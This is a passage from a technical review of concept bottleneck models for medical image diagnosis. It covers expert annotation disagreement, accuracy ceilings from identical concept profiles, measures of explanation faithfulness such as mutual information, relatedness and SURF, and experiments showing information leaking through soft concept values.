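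Where readers agree poorly, matching them is also a weak test. Wiemker, Bergtholdt and colleagues (2009), in *Agreement of CAD features with expert observer ratings*, analysed 3,000 outlines and malignancy ratings from the collection that became part of LIDC-IDRI. They found "quite modest" agreement among the experts on malignancy. A regression on a few computed image features produced ratings that they could not distinguish from an additional expert's.

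### Predicting the spread of ratings

Averaging expert ratings discards the disagreement between them. Ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have the same mean as 3, 3, 3 and 3, so a model trained on the mean learns to output 3 both when the readers see two quite different things and when they all see something intermediate.

The alternative is to train the model on the proportion of readers who chose each level, as X-Caps does for malignancy. For ratings of 2, 4, 4 and 5, the target is 25% on level 2, 50% on level 4 and 25% on level 5. The usual loss is −Σ p(k) log q(k), where p(k) is the readers' proportion at level k and q(k) is the model's. This loss is smallest when q equals p. A doctor would then see that readers tend to disagree about this nodule's spiculation, which seems more useful than a single rating of 4.

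Four ratings give a very coarse estimate of a distribution. Ratings may also differ because of readers' habits or a mistake in the records, and the model will show these differences as uncertainty about the nodule. Even so, a consensus label hides more. In the study of small solid nodules, the three radiologists disagreed about whether 179 nodules had uniform density. After a second review, they classified 109 as heterogeneous and 70 as homogeneous, and these labels then looked as certain as any others.

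### Known faults in LIDC-IDRI

Some of the disagreement in LIDC-IDRI comes from an error in how the project collected its ratings. According to The Cancer Imaging Archive, the five sites used inconsistent rating systems for spiculation and lobulation in about 100 of the first 399 cases. The archive's 2018 documentation still listed the problem as uncorrected.

Those cases are roughly a tenth of the full collection. Shen and colleagues left both concepts out of HSCNN, but this loses spiculation, one of the findings that doctors most associate with cancer. Groups that keep the two concepts train and test on some labels whose meaning is uncertain. Label errors may partly explain a low score on these concepts, and also a high one if the model has learned to reproduce the errors.

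The malignancy label has a different problem, since it records only the readers' suspicion. *Cascaded-Recalibrated Multiple Instance Deep Model for Pathologic-Level Lung Cancer Prediction* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports pathological confirmation for 117 of 1,010 patients. Of those 117, 86 had lung cancer and 31 did not, so they are hardly typical of people with nodules.

Wang and colleagues describe two patients the readers misjudged. The readers rated all three of one patient's nodules benign, but the patient had cancer. They rated one of the other patient's four nodules malignant, but surgery found no cancer. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that radiologists' subjective judgments were wrong 27.59% of the time. A model that reproduced the readers' suspicion perfectly would repeat these errors and still score 100% against their ratings.

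### When the same readers supply the findings and the diagnosis

A radiologist who rates both the findings and the malignancy of a nodule may let one judgment influence the other. For example, a radiologist who suspects cancer because a nodule is large may rate an ambiguous edge 4 for spiculation instead of 3. The spiculation rating then partly reflects the suspicion of cancer. A network that relies on size can predict both ratings well, and its two predictions will fit together convincingly even if it has learned little about spiculation.

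Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the semantic findings alone predicted malignancy with high accuracy. This could be because the findings are good signs of cancer or because readers adjusted their findings to match their suspicion, and the ratings alone cannot distinguish these explanations. A partial check would be to take the concept ratings from two of a nodule's readers and the malignancy rating from the other two. Confirmed diagnoses would provide a better check, but 117 patients is a small number for training or testing a network.

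Some datasets don't rely on expert ratings for the diagnosis. BUS-BRA, for example, has 1,875 breast ultrasound images with diagnoses from biopsy. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) adds labels for 15 concepts, but only one radiologist assigned them, so there is no way to measure how repeatable they are.

### Identical findings, different diagnoses

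Even perfectly repeatable ratings may not determine the diagnosis. If two patients have the same concept profile, meaning the same value for every concept, a strict bottleneck with hard concepts receives the same input for both and must give them the same diagnosis. If only one of them has cancer, it will misdiagnose one of them.

This puts a ceiling on accuracy. For each profile k, let n(k,y) be the number of cases with diagnosis y. The best a model can do is to give every case in the profile its most common diagnosis, so with N cases in total:

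maximum accuracy = (1/N) Σₖ maxᵧ n(k,y)

Take 20 hypothetical skin lesions with two concepts, irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil:

| Streaks | Veil | Melanoma | Benign | Most that can be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No | No | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The last column adds up to 16, so the highest possible accuracy is 16/20, or 80%. Always answering "benign" would score 60%. This ceiling applies only to accuracy, which can hide the worse problem of missed melanomas. A model that reaches 80% misses at least one of the eight melanomas, and it misses three if it answers "benign" for the tie in the second row.

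Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this calculation for Derm7pt, a collection of 1,011 skin lesions seen through a dermatologist's magnifier. Its concepts are the seven criteria of a standard melanoma checklist, such as streaks, dots and globules, and the blue-whitish veil. They used rough set theory, a mathematical method for handling cases whose available descriptions are identical.

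The 1,011 images had 305 different profiles. Fifty of these profiles, covering 306 images, included both melanomas and other lesions. The other 705 images had profiles with only one diagnosis. Choosing the most common diagnosis in each mixed profile gets 226 of the 306 right, so the highest accuracy possible from the profiles alone is (705 + 226)/1,011, or 92.1%. Always answering "not melanoma" would score 75.1%.

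The inconsistency is more common among melanomas, the most important lesions to identify. Of the 252 melanomas, 136 (54%) have a mixed profile, compared with 170 of the 759 other lesions (22%). Irregular dots and globules appear in 79% of the images with mixed profiles and 29% of the rest.

The 92.1% limit applies strictly to diagnosing from the annotated values. Nápoles and colleagues present it as a limit for every bottleneck with hard concepts, however developers train it, but a network predicts its own concept values and may predict different ones for two images that the experts annotated identically. It could then diagnose both correctly, though it would disagree with at least one annotation. A model that exceeds 92.1% must be using something other than the findings as the experts recorded them.

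The ceiling is also optimistic because a profile that occurs only once is consistent by definition, and with 305 profiles for 1,011 images, there may be many of these. In a larger collection, some of them would probably be mixed.

The inconsistency could come from bad annotations or from a checklist that leaves things out. Nápoles and colleagues think much of it reflects genuine uncertainty, because the minority diagnosis makes up 31% of a mixed profile on average, more than they would expect from occasional labeling errors. But a single wrong label produces a 50% split in a profile with two images, and four of the five most ambiguous profiles they list have exactly two.

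Their own example suggests annotation errors. They show a melanoma and a harmless seborrhoeic keratosis, both annotated as having hairpin-shaped blood vessels and no other finding. But they describe the melanoma as having diffuse, irregular pigmentation and vessels of a different shape. If dermatologists confirmed that description, the existing checklist would distinguish the two lesions.

Nápoles and colleagues removed the images with mixed profiles, which raised the ceiling to 100% but discarded more than half of the melanomas. They then trained bottlenecks with 19 image networks, and the best correctly diagnosed 90% of the remaining test images, with a concept accuracy of 70%. Because they also filtered the test images, these results apply only to lesions whose annotations already determine the diagnosis, and a clinic cannot select its patients that way.

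### Incomplete concept lists

A concept list is complete if, once the concepts are known, the image adds no further information about the diagnosis: P(y | x, c) = P(y | c). Harmanani and colleagues point out that a standard concept bottleneck relies on the assumption that the list is complete and the annotations contain no errors. Neither is realistic in medicine, where subtle cues may worry a radiologist even though every listed finding looks benign.

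A high ceiling is weak evidence that a list of concepts is complete, because adding a concept can raise the ceiling by splitting a mixed profile but never lowers it. With enough concepts, every lesion has its own profile and the ceiling is 100%, even if the concepts are unrelated to the disease.

Merging rating categories can hide a model's failure to distinguish between them. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) codes the seven Derm7pt criteria coarsely, with three levels for four of them and two for the other three. Its two concept models reached average AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85, but the AUC counts both regular and irregular streaks as "present". A model could therefore score well without telling them apart, even though the irregular ones are the warning sign.

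Predicting the disease from the experts' concept values, without the image, tests a concept list more directly. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) does this for skin disease, after converting annotations from four sources to one vocabulary. This removes the network's errors in detecting concepts in the image, so accuracy depends on the list, the annotations and the classifier.

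Developers more often compare a network with and without the bottleneck. When Harmanani and colleagues forced the diagnosis through the concepts, the AUC fell from 93.5% to 91.8% on breast ultrasound and from 82.4% to 81.8% on mammography. On bird photographs, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 67.0%. Missing concepts may explain part of these losses, but they are unlikely to explain the whole drop on birds, since Koh and colleagues' bird bottleneck reached about 80% accuracy.

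### A different hospital or scanner

Held-out cases usually come from the same collection as the training cases, so a concept score is weak evidence of how a model will perform at a hospital with different equipment or patients. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained bottleneck models for skin diagnosis with 22 concepts on one set of photographs and tested them on another with more varied skin tones and less common diseases. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 75.3% to 65.7% with one network and from 77.7% to 62.9% with another.

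A model with 11 concepts gave a more extreme result when identifying five types of white blood cell. It was 99.8% accurate on its original collection, 80.3% on a second, and 37.4% on a third, where different staining had turned the mostly blue cytoplasm pink. In such a case, a model might report the colour correctly and still misidentify the cell, because colour no longer relates to cell type as it did in training.

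The remedy from He and colleagues needs as few as four diagnosed images of each class from the new site. It identifies concepts whose predicted values vary much more at that site than in the original collection. Concepts that are unstable for most classes are set to zero, and some of the others are doubled. This raised accuracy at the new site from 37.4% to 55.0%. Retraining on the same few images raised it to 75.7%, but accuracy on the original collection then dropped to 63.0%.

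These are all diagnosis scores, and the paper doesn't report how well the predicted concepts matched annotations on the new collections. The skin collections, both original and new, have concept annotations, so the paper could have made that comparison for them. A MICCAI reviewer objected that the concept explanations remain unreliable under such large shifts. He and colleagues replied that replacing predicted concepts with annotated ones improved the skin diagnoses on both collections. This result supports their claim that the diagnosis still responds to the concepts, but it also implies that some of the predicted concept values were wrong.

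### Tying concepts to clinical guidelines

If part of the problem is that readers apply terms differently, a published guideline offers a common standard. Harmanani and colleagues built MedCBR around BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary and risk scale for breast imaging. For each training image, a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, writes a short report based on the image, its annotated concepts, its diagnosis and a paraphrase of the guideline. An image network then learns to match images with these reports while parallel heads predict the concepts and the diagnosis. Finally, a language model writes an explanation from these predictions and the guideline.

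The guideline-based reports improved diagnosis slightly, raising the AUC from 93.6% to 94.2% on ultrasound and from 83.2% to 84.0% on mammography. However, the model that writes them already has the diagnosis, which could bias its description of an ambiguous margin, much as a radiologist's description might be biased by what they already suspect.

Harmanani and colleagues also asked a radiologist to score explanations of 20 cases for how well they followed the guideline. MedGemma, a general medical model given the image and the guideline, scored between 99% and 100% on every measure but detected 35% of the cancers on ultrasound and 45% on mammography. MedCBR scored lower on most of the guideline measures, between 80% and 98%, but detected 82.5% of the cancers on ultrasound and 78.7% on mammography. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that the general models selected whichever findings gave the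 simplest explanation, even when the image did not support them.

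## Why agreement with experts does not show that the explanation was used

Even if the annotations were perfect, a network could reproduce all of them and still base its diagnosis on something else. Elton's criticism of HSCNN and X-Caps rests on this possibility. In both networks, separate branches compute the concept scores and the diagnosis from shared layers. According to Elton, both groups of developers treated these shared layers as a reason to call the scores an explanation.

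Elton replied that developers have to demonstrate a link between the two outputs, even though it may seem intuitive. Two branches can both give correct answers while using the same latent features differently. Elton added that neither group had reported how much each concept contributed to a diagnosis, and that the networks might rely on properties not on the list of concepts.

### How well the objection fits HSCNN and X-Caps

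The objection applies fully to parallel heads but less to HSCNN and X-Caps, because their diagnosis heads receive information from the concept branches, though not the displayed scores.

Most of the objection holds for HSCNN. Adding the concept branches barely raised the AUC for malignancy, so the shared features were nearly sufficient on their own, and the diagnosis head may have used the branches heavily or hardly at all. Shen and colleagues write that one benign diagnosis "correlated to" the predicted findings, and then that the findings partly explain a malignant diagnosis. Elton argues that a correlation does not justify the claim that the findings explain the diagnosis.

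For X-Caps, there is some evidence of a relation between the concept scores and the diagnosis. The diagnosis comes entirely from the six concept capsules, and LaLonde and colleagues note that the weights on each capsule give its exact contribution to a particular diagnosis. But that contribution depends on the capsule's whole vector, not just its length, which is what the user sees as a score. Suppose the spiculation capsule had two numbers instead of 16, with weights of 1 and −1. The vectors (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) would give the same spiculation score, but the first would add 0.6 to the malignancy output and the second would subtract 0.6. A user therefore cannot tell from the score alone even whether the capsule made the diagnosis more or less likely.

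### A perfect concept head that has no effect

Even perfect concept agreement does not show that the diagnosis used the concept. Suppose a network with parallel heads examines 100 nodules, 50 large and 50 small. Of these, 45 of the large nodules and 5 of the small ones are spiculated. The concept head identifies spiculation perfectly, but the diagnosis head uses only size and outputs "malignant" for every large nodule.

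| | Spiculated | Not spiculated |
|---|---|---|
| Large, output "malignant" | 45 | 5 |
| Small, output "benign" | 5 | 45 |

The concept head has an accuracy of 100%, and its kappa and AUC are both 1. If "spiculated" is paired with "malignant" and "not spiculated" with "benign", its output also matches the diagnosis in 90 of the 100 cases. A radiologist reviewing these cases would usually see a malignant diagnosis beside a correct report of spikes, and would probably conclude that the spikes had led to the diagnosis.

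The spiculation values had no effect on the diagnoses, so changing all 100 values would leave every diagnosis the same. The two outputs agree because large nodules in this collection tend to have spikes. A growing tumour may produce both the size and the spikes. This is a common cause, meaning something outside the network that makes two of its outputs vary together.

The example is simplified, but size could realistically be the hidden basis of a diagnosis, because it predicted malignancy well on its own in Tushar and colleagues' study.

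### Mutual information

Elton proposed measuring how closely the explanation and the diagnosis are related. The simplest measure would be an ordinary correlation, but that detects only straight-line relationships. Elton preferred mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(X,Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

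Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, defined as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the variables are independent. Elton's paper prints the last expression for mutual information with its signs reversed, which would make it negative or zero.

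In the example, half the nodules are spiculated and half receive the output "malignant", so each variable has an entropy of 1 bit. The table's four cells have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, which gives a joint entropy of 1.47 bits. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits, over half of the maximum of 1 bit. Elton also gives a version scaled like a correlation coefficient, √(1 − e^(−2MI)), which equals 0.72 here, with MI in natural units instead of bits.

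These values are high for a concept that the diagnosis head ignores. Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning MI(X,Y) equals MI(Y,X), so it cannot show whether either variable influenced the other, or in which direction.

A developer who suspects that size is the common cause can repeat the calculation separately for large and small nodules. The output is always "malignant" for the large nodules, with or without spikes, and always "benign" for the small ones, so the mutual information within each size group is zero. If the diagnosis head had used spiculation instead, it would have been 0.47 bits. This check works well, but only if the developer has thought of the common cause and measured it, and many latent features have no name. It also depends on the ten nodules for which size and spiculation indicate different diagnoses. Without them, the two models would give identical outputs.

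### The relatedness score

Elton's main proposal examines the layer where the two branches separate. For each concept Aⱼ, the relatedness score adds up a product over the N latent units Lᵢ in that layer, where D is the diagnosis:

R(Aⱼ) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, Aⱼ)

A unit contributes a lot to the score if it shares information with both the diagnosis and the concept. The score is zero if every unit is unrelated to at least one of them.

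Suppose the example network has two latent units, one recording whether the nodule is large and the other whether it has spikes.

| Latent unit | MI with diagnosis | MI with spiculation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Spikes | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 |

The relatedness score is 1.06, even though the diagnosis head gives the spikes unit no weight. If size and spikes were independent among the patients, both products would be zero. The score therefore shows whether the concept and the diagnosis are associated in the data, but a common cause is enough to raise it.

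The score would rise to 1.28 if the diagnosis head used the spikes unit instead of the size unit. But the score has no fixed maximum and depends on how many units carry the same information. Adding a second copy of the size unit raises the original network's score to 1.59 without changing any diagnosis, so a network that does not use spiculation can score higher than one that does.

The score can also miss a real dependence, because it is computed one unit at a time. Suppose a concept is present if and only if exactly one of two independent units is on, and each unit is on half the time. Knowing the state of either unit alone does not help predict the concept, so the relatedness score is zero even in a strict bottleneck whose diagnosis is a copy of that concept.

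Elton wanted to find out how far the concepts are "responsible for" the diagnosis, but this score does not measure that. According to a footnote in the paper, this is partly because the method measures mutual information over a set of data, not the flow of information through the network. The method is also difficult to apply in practice because it requires estimating probability distributions from a limited number of cases.

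### Information that a network contains but does not use

Experiments on trained networks support the distinction between containing information and using it. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a trained network's latent features. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains in a review of such methods, an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it.

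Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with language networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected about 70,000 training pairs in which the main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. They then trained a probe to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences. For one of their networks, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a comparison network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, the figure was 82.9%.

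The selection was imperfect because the automatic parser used to identify tenses agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time. But Ravichander and colleagues also ran synthetic tests in which the property varied randomly with respect to the task, and the networks still encoded it well above chance. Much of the information about tense came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%.

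The same thing happens with medical images. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied whether networks that detect disease also use a patient's race. Earlier work had shown that a probe could predict race from the latent features of such a network. Glocker and colleagues repeated this test on 127,118 chest X-rays and added two networks never trained on medical images. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each group from the others.

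| Source of the latent features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to detect disease | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet its features predicted race about as well as the disease network's did. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe, which tests whether race can be predicted from a network's features, to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. If the probe fails, the network is probably not using the information, but a successful probe does not show that the network is using it.

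They also trained a network with parallel heads for disease, sex and race. Its average AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the probe's, and it detected disease about as well as a network trained on disease alone. Among the main directions in which its latent features varied, sex dominated one, disease dominated another, and race appeared mostly in two others. They took this as a sign that the disease output was largely unrelated to sex and race. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a diagnosis head can combine several directions. Some of their statistical tests also found differences in the disease outputs between racial groups, and they caution that their plots could miss weak relationships.

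The same doubt would apply to the accuracy of a spiculation head added to a lung nodule network. The head might be using information that was already in the features but that the diagnosis head does not use.

### Predicting the diagnosis from the concepts

Elton's other check is to train a surrogate, a separate model that imitates the original by predicting the diagnosis from the concepts alone. If the surrogate is less accurate than the original diagnosis head, Elton concludes that the head must be using additional features. This is a sound way to detect an incomplete explanation if the surrogate is flexible enough and has enough training data. Otherwise, the gap in accuracy may only reflect a weak surrogate.

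Equal accuracy is much weaker evidence that the explanation was used, because two models can be equally accurate while making errors on different cases. In the example with 100 nodules, suppose that cancer is present in all 45 large spiculated nodules and all ten exceptions, but in none of the 45 small smooth ones. The diagnosis head, which uses size, misses the five small spiculated cancers and is right 95% of the time. A surrogate that uses only spiculation misses the five large smooth cancers and is also right 95% of the time. The two also have the same sensitivity and specificity. Elton's comparison would therefore show no gap, even though the diagnosis head uses size, which is not on the list, and ignores spiculation, which is.

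Comparing the two models' outputs case by case is better than comparing their accuracy. They disagree on ten nodules, so spiculation alone does not reproduce the diagnosis. But the head might use spiculation together with something else, or not use it at all. If every large nodule had spikes and no small one did, the surrogate would match every output even if the head used only size.

### Equally accurate models that work differently

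Elton recognised this limit and attributed it to the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for sets of models that fit the same data about equally well but work differently. A surrogate may be another member of such a set, with one way of getting from the concepts to the diagnosis while the network uses another.

Elton gives the example of a network that finds the first lumbar vertebra, L1, on CT scans. A radiologist works down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs and takes the next one. Because the network failed easily, Elton suspected that it instead looked for something like a bright object just above the kidneys. The two methods would agree on most scans but fail on different patients. Elton also cites a study of Alzheimer's disease in which equally accurate networks produced different heatmaps, even when only their random starting values differed. This evidence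 is weaker because heatmaps can be unstable even when the network has not changed, as Elton notes elsewhere. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) similarly reports that, for networks that predict how authentic people find an image, agreement in predictions or even in internal representations does not guarantee that the heatmaps agree.

Strict bottlenecks give clearer evidence because the diagnosis can depend only on the concept values. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ten bottlenecks together, rewarding them for accuracy and for predicting different concept values from one another. A model counted as equally good if its combined error was within 0.03 of a reference model's, or roughly 1.5 percentage points each on the main task and the concepts.

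One of Feng and colleagues' collections contained 10,015 images of skin lesions with 139 possible concepts. They listed the ten most important concepts in each acceptable model and found 57 different ones across the models. If all the models had relied on the same concepts, there would have been 10. Because they had deliberately trained the models for variety, the 57 shows how much acceptable models can differ rather than how much they typically do. But models that they trained separately, changing only the random starting values, still had 36 different concepts among their top tens. A language model had proposed the skin concepts and an image-text model had helped select them, so these results are weak evidence about concepts that dermatologists have annotated.

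People had annotated the concepts in a collection of animal photographs. On these photographs, one model recognised beavers mainly from what they lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another relied mostly on the absence of hands. The concept values that Feng and colleagues display for these models were all correct, so scoring them against the annotations could not have revealed that the models relied on different concepts.

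### Testing whether an explanation reproduces the output

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) use a surrogate only to test whether the explanation, exactly as the user receives it, is enough to calculate the network's output. They do not train a new model to predict the diagnosis as well as possible.

They study methods that search a trained network for concepts without using expert labels. Such a method represents each concept as a direction in the latent features and gives it an importance for each possible output, such as "cat" or "car". This differs from a concept head trained on radiologists' ratings, and none of their tests use medical images, but in both cases the question is whether the displayed concepts account for what the network did.

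Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept's value by its importance and adds up the results:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ

Here pᵢₖ is how strongly concept k for output i is present in the image, αᵢₖ is the concept's importance, and ŷᵢ is the surrogate's version of output i. Nothing in this formula needs training. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be this simple because it stands for the reasoning a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. A complicated surrogate can match the network by performing computations that the explanation leaves out.

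SURF then compares the surrogate with the network across all outputs in two ways. The first is the average absolute difference between their raw scores. The second, calculated for each image, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities match and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

Kumar and Ahuja first tested the measure itself, using a network that sorts photographs into 101 categories. They built a perfect explanation from the weights of the network's final layer, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the concepts too. If the measure is sound, the error should rise at each step. The table shows the probability error under SURF and two earlier measures, which are named after the explanation methods they were introduced with.

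| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

An explanation with random importances got a perfect score on the ICE measure, because that measure ignores importances. The completely random explanation got the best score on the version of the ConceptSHAP measure shown here, which trains a small network as its surrogate. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still predicted the same category as the network for 97.5% of the images, even though its probabilities were badly wrong. Agreement on the final answer was therefore a poor test of the explanation.

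Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven published methods, allowing each five concepts per output.

| Method | Probability error | Raw score error | Same top category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
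| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the seven is faithful. The sparse autoencoder, which learns a set of concepts shared by all the categories, did best here, but its probability error rose to 0.567 when they repeated the test on a different network. For a network that estimates age from photographs, the surrogate's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. The network's own average error was 5.14 years.

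The problem arises partly because most of these methods find the concepts for a category using only images of that category. The "cat" concepts may describe cats well and still give a meaningless score for "cat" when the image shows a car. As more concepts were added, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off.

SURF applies only to a network's final layer, where the network itself computes a weighted sum. A low error there would not show that a direction labelled "spiculation" responds to spikes. The measure also does not solve the problem of a common cause. In the example with 100 nodules, if the explanation is "spiculated, therefore malignant" and every output is treated as certain, the surrogate is completely wrong on ten nodules and right on the other 90, so its probability error is 0.10. That is about half the error of the best method in the benchmark,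 even though the concept has no effect on the diagnosis. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but an error of 0.10 would probably reassure most readers.

Kumar and Ahuja define a completely faithful explanation as one that reproduces the network's output for every possible input, and the spiculation explanation fails that standard. In practice, they have to average over a set of test images, and in a set of nodule scans, the large nodules would usually also be spiculated. An intervention separates size from spiculation by changing the spiculation value while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

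## Experiments on information hidden in concept values

In a strict bottleneck, the diagnosis head receives only the concept values. The model can still ignore spiculation and diagnose by size, as the network with parallel heads did in the example with 100 nodules, if the spiculation value also contains information about size. A soft value is a number such as 0.85. The diagnosis head can use the exact number, while the accuracy score depends only on which side of 0.5 it falls on.

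Take the same 100 nodules, and suppose that every large one is cancer and every small one is benign. A strict bottleneck with a single concept outputs these values:

| Nodule | Number | Spiculation value | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, spiculated | 45 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Small, spiculated | 5 | 0.85 | No |
| Large, smooth | 5 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Small, smooth | 45 | 0.05 | No |

The concept head classifies spiculation correctly for all 100 nodules, with an AUC of 1. The diagnosis head can learn that spiculation values of 0.95 and 0.15 indicate cancer while 0.85 and 0.05 do not, so it can also classify every nodule correctly. Someone who knew only whether each nodule was spiculated would diagnose 90 correctly. The other ten correct diagnoses come from size, which the model has encoded in the spiculation value.

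Spiculation values can encode nodule size without anyone designing them to. Large nodules in this collection tend to have spikes, so a slightly uncertain concept head will output higher spiculation values for them. The consequences for a doctor are still serious. If the model outputs "spiculation 0.85, benign" and the doctor raises the value to 0.95 because the spikes are obvious, the diagnosis changes to cancer for a reason unrelated to spikes.

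### Telling odd digits from even ones

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced leakage with concepts that were useless by design. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and proceeded as follows:

1. They selected equal numbers of odd and even digits and left out every 4 and every 5, from both the training and the test images.
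2. They defined two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both is "no" for every image, so a predictor that receives the true answers can only guess between odd and even, and should be right 50% of the time.
3. They trained a small network to output a probability for each concept. This network never received the odd/even labels.
4. They froze it and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the two probabilities alone.

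The second network was right for 69% of the test images. Measuring concept accuracy could not have revealed the information hidden in the concept values, because a concept network that gives both concepts a low probability for every image is 100% accurate.

Mahinpei and colleagues explain the result by what a soft value encodes. A concept network separates "4" from "not a 4" with a decision boundary, and its output depends on how far an image lies from that boundary. Two images can both be clearly "not a 4" and still lie at different distances from it. For a simple concept head, the formula is:

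ĉ = σ(w·z + b)

Here z is the vector of latent features, w and b are learned weights, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value w·z + b is proportional to the distance from the boundary. Since σ is always increasing, the diagnosis head can recover this value from the probability as log(ĉ / (1 − ĉ)). Each soft concept therefore passes on one coordinate of the latent features, and a long list of concepts can pass on many.

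The measurements fit this account. The images vary most along one direction, their first principal component, and an image's position along it predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. That position had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" value and −0.67 with the "is a 5" value.

Mahinpei and colleagues also built a dataset in which the true concepts were somewhat useful. Each point had two features and belonged to one of three concepts, and about 60% of the points had a positive label.

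| Input to the final predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, squeezed between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Predicted concepts, as raw scores | 95.9% |
| The two features themselves | 99.3% |

The concept network identified the right concept for only 87.0% of the test points, yet its output was much more useful for the final prediction than the true concepts were. Using raw scores instead of squeezed ones raised the accuracy of the final prediction by over six percentage points, although the concepts were the same. This accuracy is therefore poor evidence of how relevant the concepts are to the task.

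The concepts do not need a meaning. In another experiment, on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of possible images with random planes and defined each "concept" as which side of a plane an image falls on.

| Random concepts | Odd/even accuracy from true yes/no values | Odd/even accuracy from predicted soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
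| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that received the pixels directly reached 99%. With 100 meaningless concepts, a bottleneck recovered most of that accuracy.

### Leaving out a concept that the task needs

Lists of medical findings are rarely complete, so the next experiment is closer to clinical use. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent random numbers. Each of the three concepts was whether one of the numbers was positive. The label was "yes" if at least two were positive, much like a diagnostic checklist that requires two findings out of three.

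They then trained a bottleneck on only two of the concepts. If both are present, the label must be "yes", and if neither is, it must be "no". If exactly one is present, which happens half the time, the missing concept decides, and the best anyone can do is guess. The true values of the two concepts therefore allow an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.875. A network trained on the true values reached exactly those figures. (The paper's appendix puts the maximum accuracy at about 83%, which appears to be a slip.)

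The bottleneck reached an AUC of 0.999. Its two parts were trained jointly, so training could adjust the two concept values to carry any information that helped predict the label. Each value still predicted its own concept, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. But each also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where a value that contained only its own concept would have scored 0.5. A developer who checked how well each value matched its own concept would have found almost nothing wrong.

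### Sequential training, extra units and decorrelation

Information leaked in the digit experiments even though they used sequential training. Earlier work had attributed leakage to joint training, so sequential training should have prevented it. Distance from a boundary is a by-product of learning the concept, and the diagnosis head later learns to use it.

Another approach is to add an unlabelled unit to hold the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues added one to the bottleneck with two concepts, hoping it would learn to represent the missing third concept, but it did not do so reliably. Over repeated runs, its AUC for the missing concept was 0.4, with a spread of 0.4, while the two labelled units still predicted that concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The loss does not reward the network for putting the information in the unlabelled unit. Even when all three concepts were labelled,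 each unit predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67.

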